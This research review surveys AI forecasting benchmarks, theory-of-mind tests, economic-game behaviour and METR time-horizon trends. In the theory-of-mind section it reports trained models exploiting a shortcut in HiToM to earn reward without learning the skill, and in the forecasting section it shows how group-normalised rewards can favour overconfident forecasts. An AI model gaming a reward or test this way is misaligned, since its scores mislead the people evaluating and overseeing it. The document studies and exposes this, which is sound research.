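The gap has since become too small to measure reliably. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test for a superforecaster advantage gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and values of 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. If a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one that gave 0.14 would still appear about one time in seven. These results are too weak to establish that superforecasters are still ahead,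 but they don't rule it out.

The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the newest models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* therefore uses scores adjusted for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

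Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that forecasters receive the current market price with each market question. By August 2026, 442 of them had scored worse than that price, and none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. Copying the price would have scored better than almost all of them did, so a good score on these questions may partly reflect a willingness to copy it.

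Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving the same new questions to AI systems, which it calls bots, and to ten expert forecasters, which it calls Pros. It selects the ten best bots using other questions, combines each team's forecasts, and scores the bots against the Pros. If an event happens, the score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}}$$

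*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average for each season. The last column converts each average into a single forecast to show the size of the gap.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast if the Pros gave 80% to an event that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
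| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 79.8% |

In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. The spring result came from 99 questions and had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 1,300 questions.

Specialized systems that combine language models with search and other software get the best results. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. He also considers it an open question how well AI can make conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Legal advice depends on such forecasts, since a client deciding whether to settle needs to know what would happen either way.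 Conditional forecasts are also much harder to check, because only one of the two possibilities happens.

### The same model with more reasoning

The best evidence on reasoning comes from 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself. They used the same prompt, and most used the same news service. Each typically made five forecasts per question and submitted a combined one. Eight pairs used the same model at a standard and a higher reasoning setting. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the higher setting won in all eight, which would happen one time in 256 if the setting made no difference. It gives both scores for three of the pairs:

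| Model | Standard reasoning | Higher reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.56 | 11.32 | 6.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.20 | 8.94 | 2.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 | 8.62 | 2.15 |

Zero is the average score for these bots. The differences are roughly what a bot would gain by forecasting 61% to 64%, instead of 60%, for an event that then happened. That gain is modest, and eight wins are weaker evidence for it than they seem because all the pairs answered the same questions. Some pairs also compare more reasoning with less, since o4-mini reasons even at its standard setting.

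Like other experiments on thinking time, the pairs measure the value of using written reasoning, not the value of the mathematics and code training that helped develop it. Some models did well without reasoning training. GPT-4.1, with a prompt optimized for forecasting, scored 6.84, slightly above o4-mini at its higher setting (6.61) and Grok 4 (6.17). The prompt may have helped, although an optimized prompt for GPT-4.1 had done worse than the standard one the previous fall. GPT-4.5, the model closest to the superforecasters in October 2025, also had no reasoning training.

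The averages for the pairs don't show which questions benefited from more reasoning. Some signs suggest that AI systems now do best on questions about numbers. The Metaculus bot team beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numeric questions in spring 2026, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple choice. The samples were small, with nine multiple-choice questions, and in Q2 2025 the bots had done worse on numeric questions than on yes-or-no ones. On ForecastBench, AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions before it matched them on market questions. We would expect an advantage with numbers if practice at mathematics helped mainly with calculation, but we would also expect one from software that can look up a long series of prices in seconds.

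### Search, averaging and newer knowledge

The software around a model can matter as much as its reasoning setting. In the fall 2025 tournament, the top five specialized bots beat a plain version of their model by 5 to 11 points per question. *AI forecasting in 2026* equates this gap to about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

Search can explain some of that. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models five short extracts from news articles published at least a month before each question's answer became known. Accuracy rose 9% to 18% across several model families. Evidence from live forecasting is mixed. Removing search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. But when Metaculus ran DeepSeek-R1 with eleven different research setups, the version with no research was not clearly worse than the one using its usual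 news service.

Averaging forecasts also helps, for a mathematical reason. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 90% and 50%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, but the average of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09, which is 0.04 better. The improvement is the same if the event doesn't happen. Against the Pros in spring 2026, the best bot scored −4.51 alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak forecasters eventually cancels the benefit, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

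A newer model may also forecast better only because its training data includes more recent news. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' training data aged. Giving the models news articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. The Metaculus pairs avoid this problem by keeping the model the same.

### Backtests that give away the answer

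Live tournaments are slow, so researchers often use backtests, in which a model predicts events that have already happened. A backtest is fair only if the model has no information from after the forecast date, which is hard to guarantee.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that the outcome of an event may already be in a model's training data. Telling the model to ignore it doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to ignore outcomes in their training data had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models whose training data didn't include the outcomes. Developers don't always publish the date when their training data ends, and Qwen3 models give inconsistent answers when asked for it. Chandak and colleagues therefore tested their Qwen3 model only on events after its release.

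Search can leak the outcome too. A news site may update an old article without changing its date, and a search engine may rank an article highly because of what happened later. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly copies of the news instead of a live search engine.

Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. If a researcher in June collects questions of the form "Will this happen by December?" that have already been settled, almost all of them will have the answer yes, because a question like this usually can't be settled as no until December. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, avoided this by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also used another model to look for news that shouldn't have been available yet, and dropped the affected questions.

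When forecasters' scores are close, a few leaked answers can make one look better than it is. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents a system that matched superforecasters in a backtest, with a Brier score of 0.108 to their 0.111 (lower is better). Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If leaks gave away the answers to 3% of the questions, they could have lowered the score from 0.111 to 0.108, enough to account for the system's whole lead. The system also did about as well as market prices on 64 live questions, but that was too few to show which was better.

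### Training on what happened

A few teams have trained models directly on the outcomes of forecasts, which helps show what earlier reasoning training had left out. Turtel and colleagues started with a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had already learned long reasoning, mostly from mathematics and code. They gave it news headlines and questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and rewarded it with the negative of the Brier score. To measure calibration error, they sorted forecasts into ten groups by probability and averaged the gap between the stated chance and how often the events happened.

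| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| 14B model trained on outcomes | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Another version, averaging seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

o1 was more accurate than the distilled model but no better calibrated. Training on outcomes improved both accuracy and calibration, though the market remained well ahead. If the calibration gaps were about the same size in every group, better calibration would explain only about 0.005 of the 0.023 improvement in the Brier score, so most of it probably came from better discrimination. Some may have come from formatting, because an answer without a readable probability counted as 0.25.

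DeepSeek's standard method for training on mathematics also needed changing, because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. This hides how serious a mistake was, for example when an event has a 90% chance of happening and one attempt says 90% while another says 99%.

| Outcome | Brier loss for 90% | Brier loss for 99% | Advantage for 99% after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (9 times in 10) | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | +1 |
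| Doesn't happen (1 time in 10) | 0.8100 | 0.9801 | −1 |

The honest forecast loses less on average than the overconfident one. But after the division, the overconfident forecast gets an advantage of +1 nine times out of ten, and no lower than −1 when it fails. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without it.

Chandak and colleagues trained an 8B Qwen3 reasoning model on about 50,000 questions made from news articles, with answers that were usually names or places. After training, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger reasoning model. Rewarding accuracy alone damaged calibration, while rewarding the Brier score alone led the model to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Combining the two rewards reduced that to about 4%.

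*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a small Qwen model both to search and to forecast. The most reliable gains were in calibration and in how often the model submitted a forecast. It outperformed larger models mainly on questions where the market price was between 30% and 70%. Turtel and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated bets against Polymarket. Their model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied when the price was between 40% and 60%, but did no better than chance when the price was closer to 0% or 100%. Training on outcomes seems to help most when the evidence is unclear.

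These experiments show that models with plenty of reasoning training still had a lot to learn from outcomes. They can't rule out that more mathematics training would have taught the models the same things, because none of the comparisons includes a copy of the model given the same amount of extra practice on mathematics.

The benefits of forecasting training transferred unevenly. Chandak and colleagues found that training on open-ended questions alone did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they added 2,000 yes-or-no questions. Yet the finished model was also better calibrated on factual questions, graduate-level science and a broad multiple-choice exam, none of which involved predicting the future. Training on forecasts may therefore teach models how confident to be when no verifier can grade the answer immediately, although all three tests had answer keys.

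## Released models on social and emotional reasoning

Good advice often depends on what someone else knows, wants or feels. A tenant's lawyer, for example, might word a letter differently if the landlord hasn't heard about the leak. Psychologists call the ability to infer these mental states theory of mind, and their best-known test of it uses a story about someone with a false belief.

### False beliefs as bookkeeping

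Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, used a typical story. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. Then John comes home. The order of a question is the number of beliefs nested inside it:

- Order zero: Where is the cat? It is in the box.
- First order: Where does John think the cat is? He thinks it is in the basket, because he didn't see Mark move it.
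- Second order: Where does Mark think John thinks the cat is? Mark's answer would be the basket, because he knows John had already left.

Children start to answer first-order questions correctly at about age four. But a short computer program with no information about people could answer the belief questions. It would record who was in the room at each move, then report the last place where everyone named in the question had seen the cat together. A model that is good at logic puzzles could do the same.

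Ullman changed the story so that this bookkeeping gives the wrong answer. In one version, both containers are transparent, so John can see the cat when he walks in. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, still gave a 94% probability to the old location. It made the same mistake when the cat was on the containers instead of in them. It even gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although he had moved it himself. GPT-3.5 seems to have been completing a familiar story. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that published theory-of-mind tests were probably in GPT-4's training data too.

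Some of these failures may come from missing common sense rather than poor reasoning about minds. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) traced many errors on problems involving transparent containers to models failing to infer that someone who sees such a container will recognize what is in it.

### Reasoning and ordinary models

For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, so that models couldn't have memorized them. Claude earned 10 of 14 points with thinking on and 7 with it off. In one story, a man puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that he would believe the label, then corrected itself when they asked why. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes an existing ability more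 reliable rather than adding a new one.

In some stories, someone moves an object while another person is away, but that person can see it on returning because the containers are transparent or the object is on top of them. Claude scored zero on these stories in both modes. In its reasoning about one of them, it called the story "a classic false belief task" and gave the textbook answer. Fourteen questions are too few to measure the benefit of thinking precisely, but the failures show that thinking doesn't always stop a model from answering a more familiar question than the one asked.

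De Haan and colleagues reprint scores that Kim and colleagues collected in 2025. These scores show the same weakness on a larger test, which includes some questions about characters with false beliefs and others about characters with true beliefs.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 |
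| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 |

A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would score 100 on false beliefs and 0 on true ones. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini moved toward that pattern, while its average stayed at 64. A test of only false beliefs would have shown a large improvement. More effort helped o1 on true beliefs, so the problem doesn't affect every reasoning model.

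*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compared reasoning and ordinary models on three broader tests. HiToM has questions of up to fourth order, ToMATO is about conversations, and ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state. Each cell gives the ordinary model's score, then the reasoning model's.

| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o3 | 60.7, 74.7 | 82.2, 81.7 | 79.7, 81.8 |
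| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 69.4, 54.9 | 78.2, 74.9 | 76.3, 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 55.8, 48.1 | 70.5, 64.8 | 67.4, 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 58.6, 68.0 | 73.2, 71.4 | 75.4, 77.5 |

In every pair, the reasoning model did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. On ToMBench, the reasoning models' average advantage was 7.7 points for questions about beliefs, 3.2 for emotions, 2.6 for knowledge and 0.7 for intentions, but they were 0.4 points behind for desires. Reasoning therefore helped most with the questions that depend most on keeping track of information, although more than half of the gain on beliefs came from Qwen3-8B.

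R1 scored 19.6 on HiToM's fourth-order questions, and V3 scored 60.8. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lowered its HiToM score from 83.8 to 69.3 but made little difference on the other two tests. The researchers conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on complex social questions.

A length limit could explain part of this, because R1 may not have finished some of the answers it got wrong. The study capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, and R1's wrong answers cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where that cap would cut them off. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1 to 70.6, well above its score without thinking, so moderate reasoning helped in that case.

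Removing HiToM's multiple-choice options also raised R1's score, from 54.9 to 69.1. The researchers found that reasoning models often searched for ways to justify the options instead of working through the story. With up to 15 options, that search would also have used up much of the allowed length.

### Training on theory of mind

Practice on social questions might improve social reasoning even if practice on mathematics doesn't reliably do so. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested this by training seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR, each on a different combination of three collections of questions. Each of the first three rows below shows the copy trained on that row's collection alone, and the last two show the range across all seven copies.

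| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 44.4 | 82.9 |
| FANToM (conversations) | 27.0 | 91.5 |
| ExploreToM (stories) | 57.5 | 85.1 |
| OpenToM (not used in training) | 59.2 | 56.9 to 61.8 |
| FANToM questions that ask for a list of people | 43.0 | 40.9 to 45.9 |

The copies improved greatly on the tasks they were trained on and hardly at all on anything else. They failed even on the same conversations when they had to say who knew a fact instead of choosing between two answers.

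The HiToM scores also rose in a suspicious pattern. Before training, the model got 65.8% of first-order questions right and 34.2% of fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it got 73.3% of first-order questions right and 94.2% of fourth-order ones, which it was not trained on. A model that had learned to follow nested beliefs should still score lower on the deeper ones.

Sarangi and Salam inferred that the model was exploiting a pattern in the stories but didn't identify the pattern. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely one. In HiToM, the answer is almost always the object's location when the character with the outermost belief left the room. This holds for 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions.

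The cat story shows why the rule isn't theory of mind. The rule correctly answers "Where does John think Mark thinks the cat is?" with the basket, where the cat was when John left. But for "Where does Mark think John thinks the cat is?" it wrongly gives the box, because the cat was there when Mark left. HiToM evidently has few questions where the rule and theory of mind give different answers. But the rule can't explain all of Sarangi and Salam's results. A copy trained only on fourth-order questions fell to 35.0% on first-order ones, where the rule usually works, so it may have learned another trick.

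Zhong and colleagues checked eight collections and found shortcuts in four, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. They then trained the same 7B model on OpenToM, in which they had found no shortcuts. They also edited the test stories, for example replacing "like" with "dislike", so that the correct answer changed.

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | Rewritten OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
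|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 46.0 | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1 | 66.0 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| RLVR with written reasoning | 89.1 | 81.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |

This time, reinforcement learning did transfer, but modestly. Scores rose by only 2.9 points on ToMATO. They rose more on ExploreToM, but that benchmark has shortcuts of its own. Written reasoning mattered most for questions about a character's attitude. The model scored 36 on these before training, 36 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, and 76 after reinforcement learning with it.

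This makes an earlier positive result look weaker. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the score of a model with only 0.5 billion parameters from 24% to 86% on HiToM's fourth-order questions. A model that small seems much more likely to have learned the shortcut. The training neither helped nor hurt performance in mathematics.

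Training models on social reasoning does seem to improve it, as long as they can't earn the reward through a shortcut. None of these experiments trained a copy of the same model on mathematics for comparison.

### Giving and keeping

Theory-of-mind tests measure how well a model infers what others believe. Economic games also test what a model does when its choice affects other people. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models on a public-goods game in which four players start with 100 points each. Each player either keeps the points or contributes them all to a project, which doubles the contributions and splits the total equally among the four.

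| Other players who contribute | Your points if you contribute | Your points if you keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping their points always earns a player 50 more than contributing them, but each player ends up with 200 if all four contribute and 100 if nobody does. Li and Shirado ran a one-round game 100 times with each model.

| Pair | Ordinary model contributed | Reasoning model contributed |
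|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

The Claude comparison is the best controlled, because it uses one model in two modes, and it shows the smallest drop. But GPT-4o became less generous without any reasoning training. It contributed only 33% of the time when Li and Shirado made it write out 15 steps before choosing. In one shorter example, its last step was to "ensure self-interest", an aim that wasn't in the instructions.

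Whether o1 showed worse judgment depends on the goal of the game. Keeping the points is correct if the only goal is to earn them and the players will never meet again, but the prompt gave no goal and described future interaction as uncertain. A model trained on thousands of problems with one right answer could easily treat this as a game-theory exercise and give the textbook solution. That would be poor advice for someone deciding whether to help pay for a shared fence, because the neighbors will remember whether they contributed.

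The selfish choice is harder to defend in repeated games. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. These figures appear to be how much more each group earned than it would have if no one had ever contributed, since full cooperation would add 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in their group. But the GPT-4o players contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

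Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer game with seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared pool. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. If all seven shared one pool, a contributed token was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the giver. Players could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other.

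| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or fewer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 |

Every reasoning model gave less than every ordinary model. However, o3-mini gave more at higher reasoning effort, which contradicts the simple idea that thinking makes models selfish. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

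o1-mini explained one decision to give nothing by saying that it "allows me to maximize my own payoff". By that standard it did badly, since its players averaged 597 tokens over the whole game and GPT-4o's averaged 721. It had read the incentives of each round correctly but neglected what the group would do next. Generosity wasn't always profitable either. At high effort, o3-mini gave more than at low effort but earned less, 554 tokens compared with 660, perhaps because its players used punishment more often relative to rewards.

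These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Neither study can show whether mathematics training caused the difference. Developers could also have rewarded generosity more strongly when they trained the ordinary models for conversation.

### Recognizing feelings and responding to them

Researchers test emotional intelligence in two very different ways. One is a human-normed test, which compares a model's answers with those of people who took the same test. Test-takers might read about someone whose colleague has just lost a job and choose which of four responses would help most. The answer key comes from experts or the choices of a large group of people. According to *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro found that models including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini outperformed people on five such tests.

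GPT-4 came out before reasoning training became common, so a model can do well on these tests without that training. Where the answer key reflects what most people chose, a model also has an advantage from having learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

In EQ-Bench 3, by the developer Samuel Paech, a model plays a part in a difficult conversation, such as a family argument, and a judge model grades its replies. The model has to write its own replies instead of choosing from a list, and adjust when the other person reacts badly.

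A model can easily do well on a multiple-choice test of emotional understanding and badly on a test of how it responds to people. It might know that a grieving friend wants someone to listen, and choose that answer, but then give the friend a lot of advice in conversation. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) similarly distinguishes between perceiving emotions, reasoning about them and interacting with people.

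The grading methods also differ. A multiple-choice key can mark down an unusual response that would have suited this particular friend. Judge models tend to give higher scores to long, polished replies, so they can reward a warm, psychologically insightful reply that is so long the friend would find it exhausting. To find out which score is more accurate, researchers would have to ask the recipients whether the reply helped.

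## Trends across successive frontier models on checkable and judged tasks

Models can be much worse at judged tasks than at checkable ones and still improve just as fast at both. To find out whether the gap is closing, researchers need comparable results from several generations of models. They have many for software, where a program can grade the work, but very few for tasks that need a human grader.

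### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then estimated the task length at which a model's chance of success drops to half. For OpenAI's o3, the horizon was about 110 minutes. This figure measures difficulty by how long the tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

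METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation, which fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert takes, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which would be half an hour in this example.

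Task length is only a rough guide to what a model can do. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary between subjects. METR (2026) found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, partly because models perceive images poorly.

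The rate of growth is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Equal growth in time horizon doesn't mean equal improvement, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than a further tenfold increase to five hours.

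### METR's November 2026 update

METR designed its original tasks to have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. In May 2026, it warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results with longer tasks and some that call for judgment.

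The trend continued on checkable work. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold a year. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the 110 minutes reported for o3.

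Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophical arguments have no agreed set of correct scores, so the second result depends on whose scores are treated as correct.

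Newsroom America and Faisal both report that METR's staff considered none of the AI-produced evaluation designs useful, and that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Neither account defines the bar. If it was usefulness to METR, these findings can't easily both be true. They are compatible if the bar was lower, for instance competent work that METR still had no wish to use, which is roughly how Faisal reads them. In that case, models improved a good deal in a year without producing a design that METR wanted.

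Two tasks are too few to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate

The work people actually give to models is another measure of progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the company's own researchers and their coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is fast improvement, but from a much lower level than in METR's results, where the best models can finish tasks that take a week.

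Part of the difference comes from whose time is measured. METR's human times come from skilled people new to the project, and a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take a newcomer days. The researchers' requests are also less tidy than METR's tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on these requests than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

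The rise since March is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents finish 60% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones, and never improve. If the share of delegated tasks that were clearly specified rose from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would still rise from 23% to 46%.

A shift that large is unlikely, and people may instead give the agents harder work as they come to trust them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If the tasks kept getting more complex, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement.

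The results don't divide neatly into checkable and judged tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A researcher can run inference code and time it, whereas deciding whether a training run looks healthy may take some interpretation. If checkability mattered most, we might expect agents to do better on the inference tasks.

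Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's performance on real work is falling further behind its performance on tests. From data published by OpenAI and Google, Naam estimates that agents' time horizon, the length of task they complete with 80% success, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

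These ratios are less reliable than they look, because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. An 80% standard also magnifies the effect of impossible requests, an objection Naam addresses. If 15% of the tasks given to the earlier model with a two-hour horizon were impossible, it would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

| | All tasks possible | 15% impossible |
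|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 120 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

A fixed share of impossible tasks would make the gap larger, but the gap wouldn't grow as models improved, because both horizons in the right-hand column would still double whenever the model's ability doubled. The gap could grow if researchers responded to better agents by delegating more tasks that might be impossible.

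### Passing tests and getting code merged

People can grade the same piece of software by running tests and by judging its quality. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR ran the agent's solutions against tests that the projects' programmers had written and the agent had not seen. Reviewers then read 15 of the solutions and judged whether the project could merge each one into its shared code without substantial further work.

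The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 solutions was fit to merge. The sample is small, and an agent that produced mergeable solutions 18% of the time would still produce none in 15 attempts about one time in 20. The reviewers recorded what was wrong with each solution.

| Problem | Passed the tests (4 solutions) | Failed the tests (11 solutions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
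| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of quality | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the core function, solutions that passed had almost as many problems as those that failed. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing solution, about a third of the time the original tasks took. The reviewers didn't maintain the projects, and METR calls the estimates very rough. Both projects have unusually high standards, and the agent used basic software, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

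Some of the gap has little to do with judgment, because a program can check formatting and types, and a developer could add those checks to the training reward. A program that recognizes helpful documentation or maintainable code is much harder to write.

Models have since become much better at writing code that people would accept. FrontierCode 2.0, launched by the coding company Cognition in October 2026, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. We can't calculate a rate of improvement from this result and METR's because the tasks differ, but models can clearly meet the maintainer's standard sometimes.

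### A lasting chasm or a lag

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They are testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers in the first round. One round can show a gap but not that it is growing. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

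Results from Epoch AI give the chasm reading some indirect support. Progress sped up on three of four measures of capability: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon and a collection of mathematics tests. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures rely heavily on checkable tasks, so if progress on judged tasks didn't speed up as well, the gap between the two kinds of task has been growing since reasoning models appeared.

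METR's 2025 update raised the other possibility. Models made decent but incomplete progress on documentation and code quality, so those skills might be improving about as fast as core programming while lagging behind it. METR has seen a similar pattern across subjects, with horizons growing exponentially at similar rates from different starting points. If horizons double every four months, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter, as in computer use, is about two years behind. But a program can grade most tests of computer use too, so the pattern may not hold for judgment.

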